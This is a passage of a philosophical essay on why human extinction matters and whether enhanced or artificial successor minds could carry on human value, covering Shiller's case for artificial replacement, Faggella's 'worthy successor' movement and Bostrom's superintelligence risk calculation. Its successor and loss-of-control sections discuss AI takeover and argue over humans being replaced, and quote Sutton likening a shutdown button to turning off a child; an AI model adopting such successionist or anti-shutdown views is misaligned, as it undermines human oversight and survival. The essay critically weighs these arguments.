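That doesn't quite cancel the reason to continue. If extinction comes one generation later, the people who would have been last are better off, while the new last generation would otherwise not have existed at all. Handfield describes the situation with a simple formula:

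wᵢ = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)

Here wᵢ is the wellbeing of generation i, pᵢ is what its members produce and enjoy among themselves, and sᵢ(n) is what they gain from later generations carrying on their projects, which depends on n, the total number of generations. Suppose the present generation has private goods worth 10, and one more generation after it would add shared goods worth 4. Its wellbeing is 14 if it has children and 10 if it does not, so it has a reason to have them.

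But suppose also that the earth is becoming uninhabitable, and the children's wellbeing would be −8. Handfield assumes only that it is better for a sufficiently wretched generation not to exist. The parents would then have a partial reason to continue the species and an impartial reason to let it end. He thinks this conflict is almost certain to arise if humanity lasts long enough, because the sun will eventually swell and destroy the earth, and much later the universe will become too cold for life. He fears that the people who face it may not want to see that it is time to let the species end.

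Handfield's account does not support taking a risk with humanity now. He accepts that even ten or twenty bad generations might be worth enduring for good ones later, and the sun has about five billion years left. But his account implies that our reason to avoid extinction is partly a concern for ourselves, which other generations and an impartial judge would share less strongly.

His account also depends on whether humanity must actually have a future or people need only believe that it does. Handfield considers the more plausible idea that the future itself matters, so the choirmaster loses something if the singing stops, even if he never finds out. If belief were enough, a government could solve the problem by hiding an approaching asteroid.

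In a footnote, Handfield adds that the shared goods require cultural continuity. If aliens in a distant part of the universe produced the same achievements we hope for from our descendants, they would add nothing to our lives. He concludes that if cultural extinction and the end of the species ever happen separately, we should be concerned primarily about cultural extinction.

### Debts to the past and unfinished work

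People may also owe it to past generations to keep humanity going. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard consider a unanimous decision by humanity to cause its own extinction. They argue that even though everyone alive would have agreed to it, the decision would wrong our forebears who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

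Finneron-Burns has questioned whether this gives us a duty to prevent extinction. Kaczmarek and Beard reply in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* by restating their principle, which holds that if someone goes beyond their duty and makes a great sacrifice, reasonably judging that it will enable others to achieve a greater good, then failing to promote that good wrongs the person who made the sacrifice.

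The argument that humanity should continue in order to honor past sacrifices is persuasive when the sacrifice was for one definite thing. If a woman ruins her health to pay for her son's medical training, he wrongs her by dropping out in the last week because he is bored. It is harder to say how long humanity must last to honor the sacrifice of a soldier who died in 1944. Eighty years of freedom for the people he defended may already have made his sacrifice worthwhile, and he probably wasn't thinking about the year 10,000. Our obligation to earlier people is therefore a reason not to throw away what they made possible, but it may not be a reason for humanity to continue indefinitely.

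Knutzen focuses more on what humanity could still achieve than on what earlier generations are owed. He develops a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who thought that ending the human story soon would be a shame because it has been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours are incomplete. Our ancestors took about a million years to move from one kind of stone tool to the next, but humans took only about 250 years to get from discovering cells to decoding the human genome. Knutzen thinks this development has barely begun and that extinction would be bad partly because it would cut such progress short.

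Knutzen contrasts his view with Scheffler's. If people only wanted what they value to last, they could be satisfied with humanity staying exactly as it is forever. Knutzen thinks that further cultural progress matters directly. His main example is science, which lets creatures with fairly limited individual abilities discover how nature works over many generations.

Knutzen doesn't think that ending injustice is by itself a reason to keep humanity going. If humans continue to exist, they should make sure that nobody goes hungry, but there would also be no hunger if there were no humans. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere could be a reason to continue, because it is worth doing and we can't do it if we are extinct. To explain why humanity should go on, he therefore gives priority to goods that make life worth living, such as knowledge, friendship and beauty.

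Some of this business may not need finishing. Friendship, for example, has no final stage, though physicists might reach one in their field by discovering every law of nature. Handfield also points out that if only the highest achievement counts, the reason to continue disappears once humanity has passed its peak. He quotes Thomas Hurka's remark that many people think Muhammad Ali's career would have been better without his last fights. But we have no good evidence that humanity has reached its peak, so this is a weak objection to continuing now.

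Masny (2025) raises another difficulty for Knutzen's claim that further cultural development would make humanity's collective history more meaningful. *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* argues that if a history has meaning in the way a person's life does, our reasons to prevent extinction differ substantially from those Knutzen gives. The comparison can shift the emphasis away from completion. For example, we do not usually think that a botanist's life lacked meaning just because she left some plants unclassified.

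### Fanciullo's objection

In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues against all views on which humanity's continued existence has value beyond the welfare of future people. These include Frick's view, Kaczmarek and Beard's, and Scheffler's claim that we have reasons independent of our attachments to continue the chain of generations. He grants that such views are more attractive at first sight than counting welfare alone, but argues that their defenders cannot say how much the additional value is worth.

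In his cases, extinction means that people gradually stop being born, so nobody dies early. He first compares it with a future in which people keep being born indefinitely but all have miserable lives. Extinction is clearly better, and the people he criticises can agree. He thinks it is also better than a future in which every life is just barely not worth living. If every life is just barely worth living, he expects everyone to prefer continued existence.

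Fanciullo then moves between the last two futures by changing one life at a time. For illustration, suppose there will be 1,000 more people, and each life is worth either +1 or −1. If 500 lives are good and 500 are bad, total welfare is 0. Someone who counts only welfare will say this is as good as extinction, while someone who thinks humanity has additional value will say it is better. Now make one of the good lives bad, so that total welfare is −2. Is it still better for humanity to continue?

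If the answer is no, Fanciullo says, the additional value is no more than the difference between a life barely worth living and one barely not worth living, so it would hardly ever affect a decision. If the answer is yes, the bad lives must outweigh humanity's value at some later point. If that value is 100, continuing is better than extinction with 451 good lives and worse with 449. Fanciullo thinks that any reason for setting the value at 100, rather than 60 or 400, would be arbitrary.

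A defender might reply that some things are too different for an exact comparison. Neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, but they were not exactly equal either, because one more good paper would not have made Einstein the greater. Perhaps extinction and the survival of humanity with slightly negative welfare are related in the same way. Fanciullo accepts that this is coherent, but there would still have to be a first point at which continuing became definitely worse than extinction. The only principled place he can find for that point is where the last good life disappears, and he doubts that one barely good life among so many bad ones could matter that much. He adds that anyone who thinks a future of barely bad lives is better than extinction can start with worse lives, and the same problem will appear.

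However, people who count only welfare face similar questions. They have to decide, for example, whether a life with a happy childhood, two good friends and twenty years of painful illness is barely worth living or barely not. Fanciullo's calculation looks precise because he stipulates which lives fall on each side of that line. Nobody knows exactly how much liberty is worth a given amount of safety, but most people don't conclude that only one of them matters. Fanciullo admits he has not proved that the additional value is unreal, since there may be a right answer that we cannot identify. He still thinks we should be suspicious of it, because counting welfare alone gives a straightforward answer in each case.

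According to a Queen's University summary of his paper, the philosopher Owen Clifton observes that a dystopia may contain a greater net sum of happiness than a utopia. If only the sum matters, losing such a dystopia would be the greater loss, which is as hard to accept as Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion.

The best reply to Fanciullo is that humanity's additional value may depend on how well people's lives are going. Frick says we have reason to ensure that humanity survives in a flourishing state, not that it "grimly soldiers on". *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025) calls such views conditional value views and argues that many of them avoid the recent objections entirely, though each version has drawbacks. Fanciullo's first answer confuses the condition for humanity having this value with how much value it has. Even if the value disappears when total welfare falls below zero, it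 could have been large before.

Any value humanity has beyond its members' welfare could increase gradually with their total welfare. Suppose this extra value is 0 when total welfare is 0, rises steadily to 300 as total welfare reaches 100, and then stays at 300. Humanity then adds little when lives are barely worth living, because it is barely flourishing. If the extra value instead disappeared suddenly, making one life slightly worse could destroy something enormous, which would be strange.

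Humanity's value beyond welfare can still change a decision. Suppose a safe policy leads to a future with total welfare of 200, while a gamble has an even chance of producing 600 or extinction. Leaving aside the harm of the deaths, the gamble has an expected welfare of 300, so it is better if only welfare counts. If humanity's survival adds a further 300 in value, the safe policy is better, since it is worth 200 + 300 = 500 and the gamble is worth 0.5 × (600 + 300) = 450.

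The reply shows that humanity's value can be large without requiring us to prolong misery, but it doesn't justify a maximum of 300. In this example the safe policy is better only if the maximum is more than 200, which equals the total welfare of the safe future. Two people who agree that humanity has final value could easily disagree about whether the maximum is that high. Fanciullo's worry about arbitrary weights is therefore more serious for someone deciding whether to take a gamble than for someone who only wants to know whether humanity has final value.

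### Whether one uniform culture would be enough

Over the next three centuries, all peoples could freely merge into one, with the same language, customs and songs. They could be happy and inventive, and study the past with affection. This future would not threaten the value Frick finds in humanity, because people would still have the abilities he considers special, such as using complex language, responding to moral reasons, making art and having a sense of history. He also compares humanity to individual cultures, which he thinks are valuable for their own sake. He could therefore regret the loss of each culture, but that would be a separate reason from the value of humanity. Finneron-Burns's definition of humanity requires culture, but not more than one.

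Scheffler's account gives more reason to protect particular cultures. A Welsh poet may need future readers of Welsh, and the same number of English readers would not be a substitute. Handfield's shared goods include hopes like hers. But this reason is only as strong as people's concern for their culture's future, and it would fade if the Welsh gradually lost interest in their language. Handfield suggests that we regret the death of a language because our own lives are poorer in a less varied world. On that view, the last generation before the merger has a better reason to object than its contented great-grandchildren would.

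Kaczmarek and Beard's principle could protect a culture even after its members had stopped caring about it. Some people have gone to prison to keep a language alive, and letting that language die might wrong them if a great good depended on its survival. The principle does not protect a culture that nobody made sacrifices for, however distinctive it is.

Knutzen could value variety as a means to progress, since several artistic traditions will probably explore more possibilities than one. But a single worldwide community of scientists could finish physics, and might finish it sooner if its members all spoke the same language.

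A person could think that humanity has immense final value and not mind whether it has seven thousand languages or one. This indifference to diversity hardly matters when deciding whether to gamble with human survival, because extinction would end every language, but it matters a great deal if uniformity makes people safer. If a world government could lower the risk of extinction by making everyone alike, the value of humanity would be a reason to let it do so.

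## Could enhanced or successor minds carry on what is valuable in human life?

Enhancement, coexistence and replacement raise different problems, though people often discuss them together as "the posthuman future". Enhancement changes people who already exist and can refuse, such as a violinist offered a drug that would double her memory and let her learn a concerto in a day. Coexistence adds new kinds of mind to a world that still has humans in it, as when a conscious machine joins the violinist's orchestra. Replacement puts new minds where humans would have been, and machines might make all the music long after the last human musician has died. It therefore requires human life to end, or nearly end.

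The borders between enhancement, coexistence and replacement are blurred. If every violinist took a stronger enhancing drug each year, their distant descendants might have less in common with us than a machine that plays in an orchestra does. Coexistence also comes in degrees. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes that people give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. Humans would live on without being in charge. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which gives Dean Ball's own views and not the company's, describes how humans might lose control even if nobody proposed it. Companies that let machines run everything could outcompete those that waited for human managers, until markets served machines as much as people. Ball opposes this. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human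 Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he thinks humans should keep their leading place because they built civilisation, so any AI system that joins the conversation is joining a human one. Still, humans could lose control without being replaced, as when a violinist loses her say in how society works but keeps her orchestra.

### Goods that only other minds could enjoy

The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes a 2006 essay in which Bostrom asks readers to imagine their 170th birthday, when they feel stronger than ever, find joy in every day and have invented new forms of art. Bostrom uses "posthuman" to mean someone whose health, thinking or emotional life goes far beyond what any human could reach without new technology. He thinks a posthuman life could contain goods that we cannot now appreciate because our brains are limited, just as a chimpanzee's brain is too limited for it to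 appreciate a string quartet.

Bostrom argues that goods we cannot appreciate can still be valuable for us. He draws on the philosopher David Lewis's theory of value, which holds, roughly, that a thing is valuable for you if you would want to want it once you knew it fully. A boy who has heard only advertising jingles may be someone who would love Bach. If so, Bach's music is already good for him, although he has never heard it. In the same way, some posthuman art might already be good for us.

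Nicholas Agar replies in *Humanity's End* (2010) that some goods are good only for beings of a certain kind. Finishing a marathon is a great achievement for a woman who has trained for years, but it would be like walking to the shops for someone who could run the distance in ten minutes without getting out of breath. Agar can accept that posthumans would have excellent lives by their own standards, but he denies that this makes it good for us to become them, because we would lose much of what is good for creatures like us.

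Bostrom and Agar may both be right. Bostrom gives a good reason to think there are goods beyond our reach, and Agar gives a good reason to think that reaching them would mean losing goods we have now. Children face a similar loss. A four-year-old will grow out of hide-and-seek, and nobody thinks she should stay four to keep it. But she is surrounded by adults who have already grown up and can tell her what to expect, while no posthuman can do the same for us. This favours changes small enough that the people who try them can report back.

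Agar's view gives living humans a reason to stay human, but it is less useful as an argument against replacing humans with successor minds. If values depend on the species, those minds could have goods that are excellent for them, and no humans would be left to miss human goods such as the marathon.

### Shiller's case for replacement

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), gives the clearest argument that humanity should make way for something better. It runs roughly as follows:

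1. People will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant trait that natural minds have, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and hopeless desires, so these minds could have much better lives than ours.
3. Resources are finite, and they would do more good if people spent them on artificial creatures instead of on future humans.
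4. If a fairly small sacrifice by people now alive would make later generations much better off, they should make it, even if it changes who those generations are.
5. Humanity could die out gradually and in reasonable comfort, so the cost to people now alive would be comparatively low.
6. So once we can create such creatures, we should bring about our own extinction to make room for them.

Invented numbers help show why the argument is powerful. Suppose the Earth can support ten billion humans or, because they need no farmland, 100 billion artificial creatures. Each human life contains 50 units of welfare and each artificial life 90. Each human generation would then have a total welfare of 500 billion units, and each artificial generation 9,000 billion. If eight billion living people each lost 10 units by giving up the hope of grandchildren, the one-time loss would be 80 billion. Someone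 who cares about average welfare instead of the total would also prefer the artificial population, because its average is 90 and the human average is 50.

Shiller calls replacing humans with artificial offspring the "good and decent thing" to do, but he does not say it would be wrong to refuse. He rules out force and suicide, and he thinks people may keep the right to have human children if they want them. He also thinks the last humans need not be lonely, because their artificial offspring would keep them company.

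Much depends on the fourth premise. Shiller supports it by comparing it with a widely accepted principle, that we should not enrich ourselves when doing so harms future generations far more than it benefits us. It would be wrong to keep heating the climate for profit, even though the people who suffer most would never have existed if we had chosen differently. He argues that because our choices affect who is born, the wrong must lie in choosing a worse-off population over a better-off one, rather than in making particular people worse off. If so, we should have just as much reason to choose the better-off population when that requires a sacrifice. He adds that nearly every policy with distant effects will harm some people and help others, so if benefits counted for nothing, we could justify almost none of these policies.

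That last point shows only that benefits can make up for harms, not that we must pursue benefits when we could leave things alone. Shiller mentions the reply that we must not make the future worse than its present course but need not make it better. He answers that when the future depends so heavily on our choice, there may be no present course to compare against. But there seems to be one in this case, because people will go on having children as they always have unless they decide otherwise.

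The second premise is also open to doubt. Philosophy Now's *After The Humans Are Gone* argues similarly that evolution built our worst behaviour into us, so education will not cure it. Yet slavery was legal across most of the world three centuries ago and is now a crime nearly everywhere, without any significant change in human genes. Shiller could accept this and still say that starting afresh is easier than repairing an old design. He makes the same reply to people who would rather perfect humans than replace them, and adds that even a perfect human needs a lot of food and space.

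### The search for a worthy successor

Shiller's paper is a philosophical argument from assumptions, but some people in the AI industry now want something like the outcome it argues for. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The organiser, AI market researcher Dan Faggella, wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so far above us that we would want it to take our place. The audience included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that influence American AI policy. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed.

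Some proponents of enhanced or successor minds were transhumanists, who want to improve human beings and keep some version of them going. Others wanted descendants that would leave humanity behind. A biologist hoped people would merge with AI but expected only a select group to make the transition, so his proposal was enhancement for a few and replacement for everyone else. Bakewell, in *Sarah Bakewell on Posthumanism, Transhumanism*, objects that both groups treat present-day humanity as something to leave behind.

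Merging with AI may not be a stable compromise. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that surgeons could already implant guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone, but then the grandmasters stopped adding anything. Alexander expects that people who merge with AI will eventually stop adding anything too.

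Faggella holds that a worthy successor should surpass humanity in capability, intelligence and ability to survive. Wisdom of Crowds' *Humanity Matters* quotes this formula without naming him. Wright (2026) interviewed him in *AI After Us*, and they discussed two traits such a being would need. Faggella's own essays call for consciousness and "autopoiesis", meaning the ability to keep developing new powers and new kinds of value. At the symposium he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it, and asked why we should not let AI carry the flame further if it could.

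These criteria don't include any inheritance from human culture. A civilisation of conscious, inventive aliens that had never heard of us would meet them as well as anything we built. The criteria are also hard to meet, which may be why Faggella, according to LeBigData's *Et après l'humain ?*, wants to slow AI down until people can be sure it is heading in the right direction. By contrast, Vox describes the "effective accelerationists", led by the physicist Guillaume Verdon, as wanting advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense. Someone can accept Shiller's argument about ideal creatures and still be horrified at giving the world to whichever machine a company finishes first.

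### Is it prejudice to side with humans?

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery opposes replacing humanity because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers. She would not have her relatives sterilised to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She does not claim that a good life requires living cells, and agrees that this would be hard to defend. She can accept very gradual change, in which each generation comes from the last and approves of what follows. She contrasts this with a story about chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become wise and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

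Being born with a preference does not justify it, since evolution also gave us an urge to hurt our rivals. But most people endorse their love for their families after thinking about it, and not their urge to hurt rivals. Family love also has recognised limits. A mother may spend her savings on her own daughter's education, but she may not steal another girl's savings to do it. People who have human children instead of creating successor minds take nothing from those minds, because they do not yet exist. Once such minds exist and have feelings, Panickssery's preference would not justify mistreating them.

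The charge of speciesism is that favouring humans because they are human is like favouring white people because they are white. According to Vox, Google co-founder Larry Page made this charge in 2015 against Elon Musk, who did not want digital minds to take over. The charge has some force even when no existing being suffers. Suppose a man hoped that every race but his own would gradually stop having children. He might wish nobody any harm and promise to love his grandchildren, but his hope would still be racist. Panickssery has to explain why her own hope is different.

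In "The Human Prejudice" (2006), Bernard Williams tried to explain how favoring humans differs from racism. He thought the charge of speciesism wrongly assumes that our concern for humans needs the approval of some wider point of view, such as the universe's. He argued that the universe has no point of view, that humans matter to us, and that we have only human values to reason with. He also noticed that racists seldom give "he is black" as their whole reason. They usually add something false about intelligence or character, which suggests that even they do not think race is enough of a reason. People give "she is a human being" as a reason without adding anything.

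Williams then imagined that wise and fair-minded aliens arrive and conclude, with good evidence, that the world would be better without us. Some humans might accept the argument and offer to help. Williams thought the only thing left to ask these humans was which side they were on. Peter Singer, who popularized the term "speciesism", objected that people ask the same question in racial and religious conflicts, where the answer doesn't show who is right.

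Williams has an answer to Faggella, who urged his audience to ask "the cosmic questions", as if there were a cosmic standpoint from which humans might rank below machines. He has less of an answer to Shiller, whose argument needs only the ordinary human thought that a stranger's happiness matters because it matters to the stranger. If we care about the happiness of people who will live in the year 3000, we can ask why we should not care as much about the happiness of machines.

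Alexander also imagines aliens, in his case an approaching fleet whose intercepted messages reveal a plan to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He thinks even Page would support the humans, and that this would be no more bigoted than a Native American not wanting English colonists to wipe out her people. He appeals to the basic rights to life, liberty and property, and says he would be most willing to accept AI successors if they did not take over by force. That is sensible, but Shiller has already ruled out force. If people had fewer children each generation and left the Earth to their machines, nobody would have violated those rights, and Alexander's example would give no reason to object.

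Another way to oppose successionism is to ask why people believe it. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, suggests that it relieves a painful conflict. Many people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they do not want to see themselves as villains. Believing that humanity's replacement is natural, or even heroic, removes this discomfort, so the belief can spread whether or not it is true. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he says that this explanation does not refute it. One reader complained that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering them, and that someone could write a similar essay about people who worry about AI safety. Shiller offers a similar explanation for opposition to successionism, that attachment to our own species biases us in its favour. Kulveit's explanation gives us a reason to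 discount AI builders' enthusiasm as evidence for successionism, but it does not challenge any premise in Shiller's argument.

### Which traits matter, and who counts as us

Whether replacement would be a disaster depends, for Alexander, on details such as whether the successor is conscious, consists of distinct individuals, and cares about art, science and philosophy. In his most optimistic scenario, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember us fondly, argue about politics and make art that we could no more understand than a caveman could understand *Ulysses*. In his most pessimistic scenario, an unconscious machine turns the galaxy, including every trace of human history, into paperclips.

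He does not think these traits come automatically with intelligence. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would still study physics, because physics would help it make them. But music may be an accidental result of how human brains are built, or a way for people to show off to one another, and a machine ruthlessly optimised for one task might have no use for it. It is also unclear whether millions of copies of one AI system would be more like a nation than like a single mind.

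Someone would have to decide which traits to give successor minds. A Buddhist monk might leave out ambition, which a Californian entrepreneur might consider the most important trait. Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça suggest that an algorithm could make the selection, but someone would still have to tell it what counts as a good successor, and the monk and the entrepreneur would disagree about that too. Human cultures have tried many answers to the question of how to live without settling it. If a small team designed our successors, its answer could displace all the others.

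Perhaps some successor minds would not replace us, because each would be one of us. Sauchelli argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* that this depends on what kind of thing a person is. According to animalism, each of us is a human organism, so a machine could not be one of us, even if it shared our tastes. According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self. Many people think that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, you would go with it, which suggests that you are not the body you left behind. The psychological approach at least allows that a mind on a computer could be one of us.

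Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage gives all our descendants new inherited traits, until biologists rightly class them as a new species. They still speak some of our languages, enjoy most of our art and improve on our technology. It seems wrong to say we have gone extinct. But he notes that it is difficult to define "us" broadly enough to include these descendants while still excluding a dangerous AI that has killed everyone else.

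The beings in this example seem human mainly because of their ancestry and their familiarity with our culture. An AI could also be familiar with our culture, and it could have something like human ancestry, since people would have made it. But calling it human would not bring back anything already lost. If successor minds spoke only English and computer code, for example, Catalan would be a dead language whether or not those minds counted as human.

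### A wider range of minds, or copies of one

Shiller considers the objection that we should preserve humans for the sake of diversity, as we preserve pandas and blue whales. He grants that something valuable would be lost if identical artificial creatures filled the Earth, however good their lives were. But he says that humans vary only within narrow limits, since we have much the same bodies, feelings and goals, and that designers could make far more varied creatures with the same resources. Noema's *The Space Of Possible Minds* similarly treats humans and today's AI systems as two points in a much larger range.

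On Stirling's measure, Shiller could easily be right. If there are 100 equally large human cultures, each differing from the others by 1, D is about 0.5. Five equally common kinds of artificial mind that differ from one another by 10 would give ten pairs, each contributing 10 × 0.2 × 0.2, so D would be 4. Anyone who valued only diversity should then prefer the artificial minds. But if humanity remained as a sixth kind, equally common and just as different from the rest, D would rise to about 4.2. Diversity is therefore a reason to prefer coexistence to a world without humans, provided that humans are different enough from the new minds.

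The outcome also depends on what the designers want. If 100 billion copies of one mind fill the Earth, D is 0. Shiller's third premise, that we should use resources where they produce the most wellbeing, may favor such uniformity. If one design produces more wellbeing per unit of energy than any other, every creature of a different design slightly lowers the total. Many designs might be equally good, and then variety wouldn't lower the total. But copying a digital mind is easier than inventing a new one, so there might still be little variety unless someone insisted on it.

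Shiller further replies that humans have destroyed so many species and habitats that an artificial population could leave the world more varied by using part of the Earth and returning the rest to nature. This is a serious point, though a smaller human population with better farms could return a lot of land as well. He also doubts that it would be fair to create humans, who would be worse off, just to add variety. But it is hard to see who would be treated unfairly, since a child with a good human life could not have been an artificial creature instead, and Shiller himself stresses that our choices affect who comes to exist.

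Finally, he suggests keeping a token number of humans in small communities. That gives up extinction, the boldest part of his conclusion, and it would not preserve much human variety either. Fifty villages of a few hundred people might keep alive fifty of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. On Stirling's measure, if humans made up 1 per cent of the population in the example above, they would raise D only from 4 to about 4.02. How large a share humans should have is a further question, but a token share would satisfy only someone who cared just that our species still existed.

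### Whether it is enough to inherit the records

At the New York symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that it would be all right if no humans survived. He said that AI systems had learned from human text, so in a sense the human spirit would live on. His argument has some merit. Unlike an archive of Welsh poems, an AI system can write new ones, teach Welsh and argue about which of the old poems is best, so a successor like that would do more than preserve a dead culture.

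Some people go further and think of AI systems as our children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who asked whether parents would want a button that turned their child off for doing the wrong thing. He saw nothing "sacred about human DNA", even if the machines decided to wipe us out. Children replace their parents and often reject their beliefs. Patten's account of culture, on which each generation grows up under the influence of the one before, allows for that. If people raised artificial minds among them for decades, took them to weddings and argued with them about politics, those minds might well count as heirs on Patten's account.

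Reading a civilisation's text is not the same as growing up in it. Many languages have little or no writing, and people everywhere leave out what they think too obvious to mention, such as how close to stand to a stranger. A machine can describe the Ramadan fast in detail, but it never gets hungry, so it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to keep the fast. Human writing might also lose its influence on machines over time if each generation of them learned mainly from the one before.

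The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* proposes a "Shakespeare test", which asks whether future minds could still appreciate the works they inherited. One advantage of the test is that it allows people to change. People who watch *Othello* today do not live as the Elizabethans did, but they know what jealousy is. A mind that had never loved anyone or feared losing them could write a competent essay on the play and still miss what it is about. However, the test measures whether minds are alike, not whether a culture has continued. A Japanese audience can love *Othello* without belonging to Shakespeare's culture, and successors who loved it might never have heard Navajo spoken.

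Scheffler thought that much of what we do would lose its point if nobody came after us. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that artificial offspring with some human-like qualities could provide a "collective afterlife", in which others live on after us, and so make the lives of people now alive more meaningful. How much comfort this gives probably depends on a person's work. A mathematician might be comforted if the machines went on to prove her conjecture, and a choirmaster if they sang and perhaps enjoyed it. A cancer researcher probably would not be comforted, since machines do not get cancer.

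### If the successors felt nothing

Successors might write Welsh poems and disagree about them without having any experiences. Then there would be nobody for whom the poems, or anything else, was good. Alexander thinks it might be a total loss if consciousness disappeared from the universe. He hopes that any mind clever enough to outcompete us would be at least as conscious as we are, but he allows that only a few ways of processing information may involve consciousness.

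Shiller assumes that artificial minds can be conscious, and gives a short argument for this in a note. Neurons seem to control everything we do. If engineers can copy what neurons do, they should be able to build a creature that acts just as we do, and we would be under considerable pressure to think it felt as we do. This argument is persuasive for a machine that copies a brain neuron by neuron, but less so for one that learns to talk by studying what people have written. Such a machine could describe grief convincingly whether or not it felt any, because it had read so many descriptions.

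Uncertainty about whether machines would be conscious may not change the result of an expected-value calculation. In the earlier example, a human generation had a total welfare of 500 billion and an artificial one 9,000 billion. If unconscious machines count for nothing, replacement has the higher expected welfare whenever the chance that they are conscious is above about 5.6 per cent. By this calculation, someone who was 90 per cent sure that the machines would feel nothing should still replace humanity. Few people would accept this, and those who reject it can point out that nobody has to be risk neutral about everything that matters.

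Machines that could feel might feel mostly pain, and a world of such beings would be worse than an empty one. LeBigData reports that Michael Edward Johnson, a speaker at an earlier gathering of Faggella's in San Francisco, warned that building a being that could suffer without letting it pursue what is good would be a new kind of slavery.

Shiller says that someone who resists his argument only because machines may not be conscious "leaves the moral question untouched". He is right, because better science might one day remove the doubt. Until then, the doubt is a reason to want variety even if variety is not good in itself. If engineers are wrong about whether one design is conscious, they are wrong about every copy of it. A world with several very different kinds of mind is therefore less likely to end up with no conscious experience at all. Humans are the kind we have most reason to include,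 because each of us knows that at least one human is conscious, and other people have brains much like our own.

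## How much weight can culture carry against a much better future?

Suppose science settles the doubt about machine consciousness, and the future on offer would be far better than the one people can expect without it. Human culture may still be worth keeping, but anyone who wants to keep it must decide how much of the better future they would give up for it. It is easy to answer "a great deal" without noticing what else that implies. In a survival gamble, we can express the answer as the highest chance of universal death that they should accept.

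### How Bostrom reaches 97 per cent

Bostrom's simplest calculation, which he calls a go/no-go model, compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He estimates that the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence, since world life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, where between 0.05 and 0.08 per cent of people that age die each year. At a constant annual death rate of 0.07 per cent, a person could expect to live about 1/0.0007 more years, which he rounds to 1,400.

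These are the lifespans in the earlier example of the woman offered a risky treatment, so the limit is the same. Launching raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97.1 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. Bostrom also considers people who value an extra decade more in a short life than in a long one. With the degree of caution he takes from health economics, the limit falls only to about 93 per cent. It falls much further if people care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the 40 years count as about 18 and the 1,400 years as about 33, so the limit is 44 per cent.

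Some people think a life is complete after about seventy years, so most of the 1,400 years would add little. Bostrom replies that old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch could cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the next year of life, but weaker evidence about whether they would value the next thousand.

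### What people want besides more years

Bostrom's calculation leaves out future people. In a footnote, he admits that the living may have preferences about future generations, and that an old man may want to wait for the sake of his grandchild. He thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because the young also have parents and grandparents who cannot wait. But this argument covers only concern for people alive now. A grandmother may also want her grandchildren to have grandchildren, or want people to keep singing in Welsh after everyone she knows has died.

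Culture counts in the model only if it improves the lives of people alive now. If choirs make people happy, a world without them has a lower quality of life, and Bostrom's fuller formula allows for that. Whether anyone sings after the present singers are gone doesn't affect the model's result.

In the comments on the paper's online version, Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years does not include, such as a world that does not end and that they can understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more complicated view and is therefore worth studying separately. He had "lamely" left the wish for the world not to end for possible future work. He thought AI could help people understand the world by explaining it, and remarked that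 most people already find their devices a mystery.

Studying one consideration at a time is reasonable, but the conclusions then hold only if nothing else matters. Another commenter complained that the paper often omits this condition, for instance when it concludes that surgery is the appropriate comparison. He also asked what the same reasoning would have implied for earlier generations. Suppose that people in 1300 had 25 years left on average, and that an alchemist offered a potion with a 2 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 98 per cent chance of killing them all. By this reasoning they should have drunk it, since the expected 28 years (0.02 × 1,400) is more than 25, and we would almost certainly not be here.

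It is less clear how much people care about the distant future. One commenter pointed to falling birth rates, and to a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked about human extinction in the plainest way did not find it uniquely bad. The birth rates are weak evidence, because a couple who want humanity to continue can still decide against a third child if they expect other people to have children. The study is better evidence, though people who don't find extinction uniquely bad can still think it very bad. Bostrom observed that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones, and his critic replied that caring less about future people is different from being indifferent to extinction.

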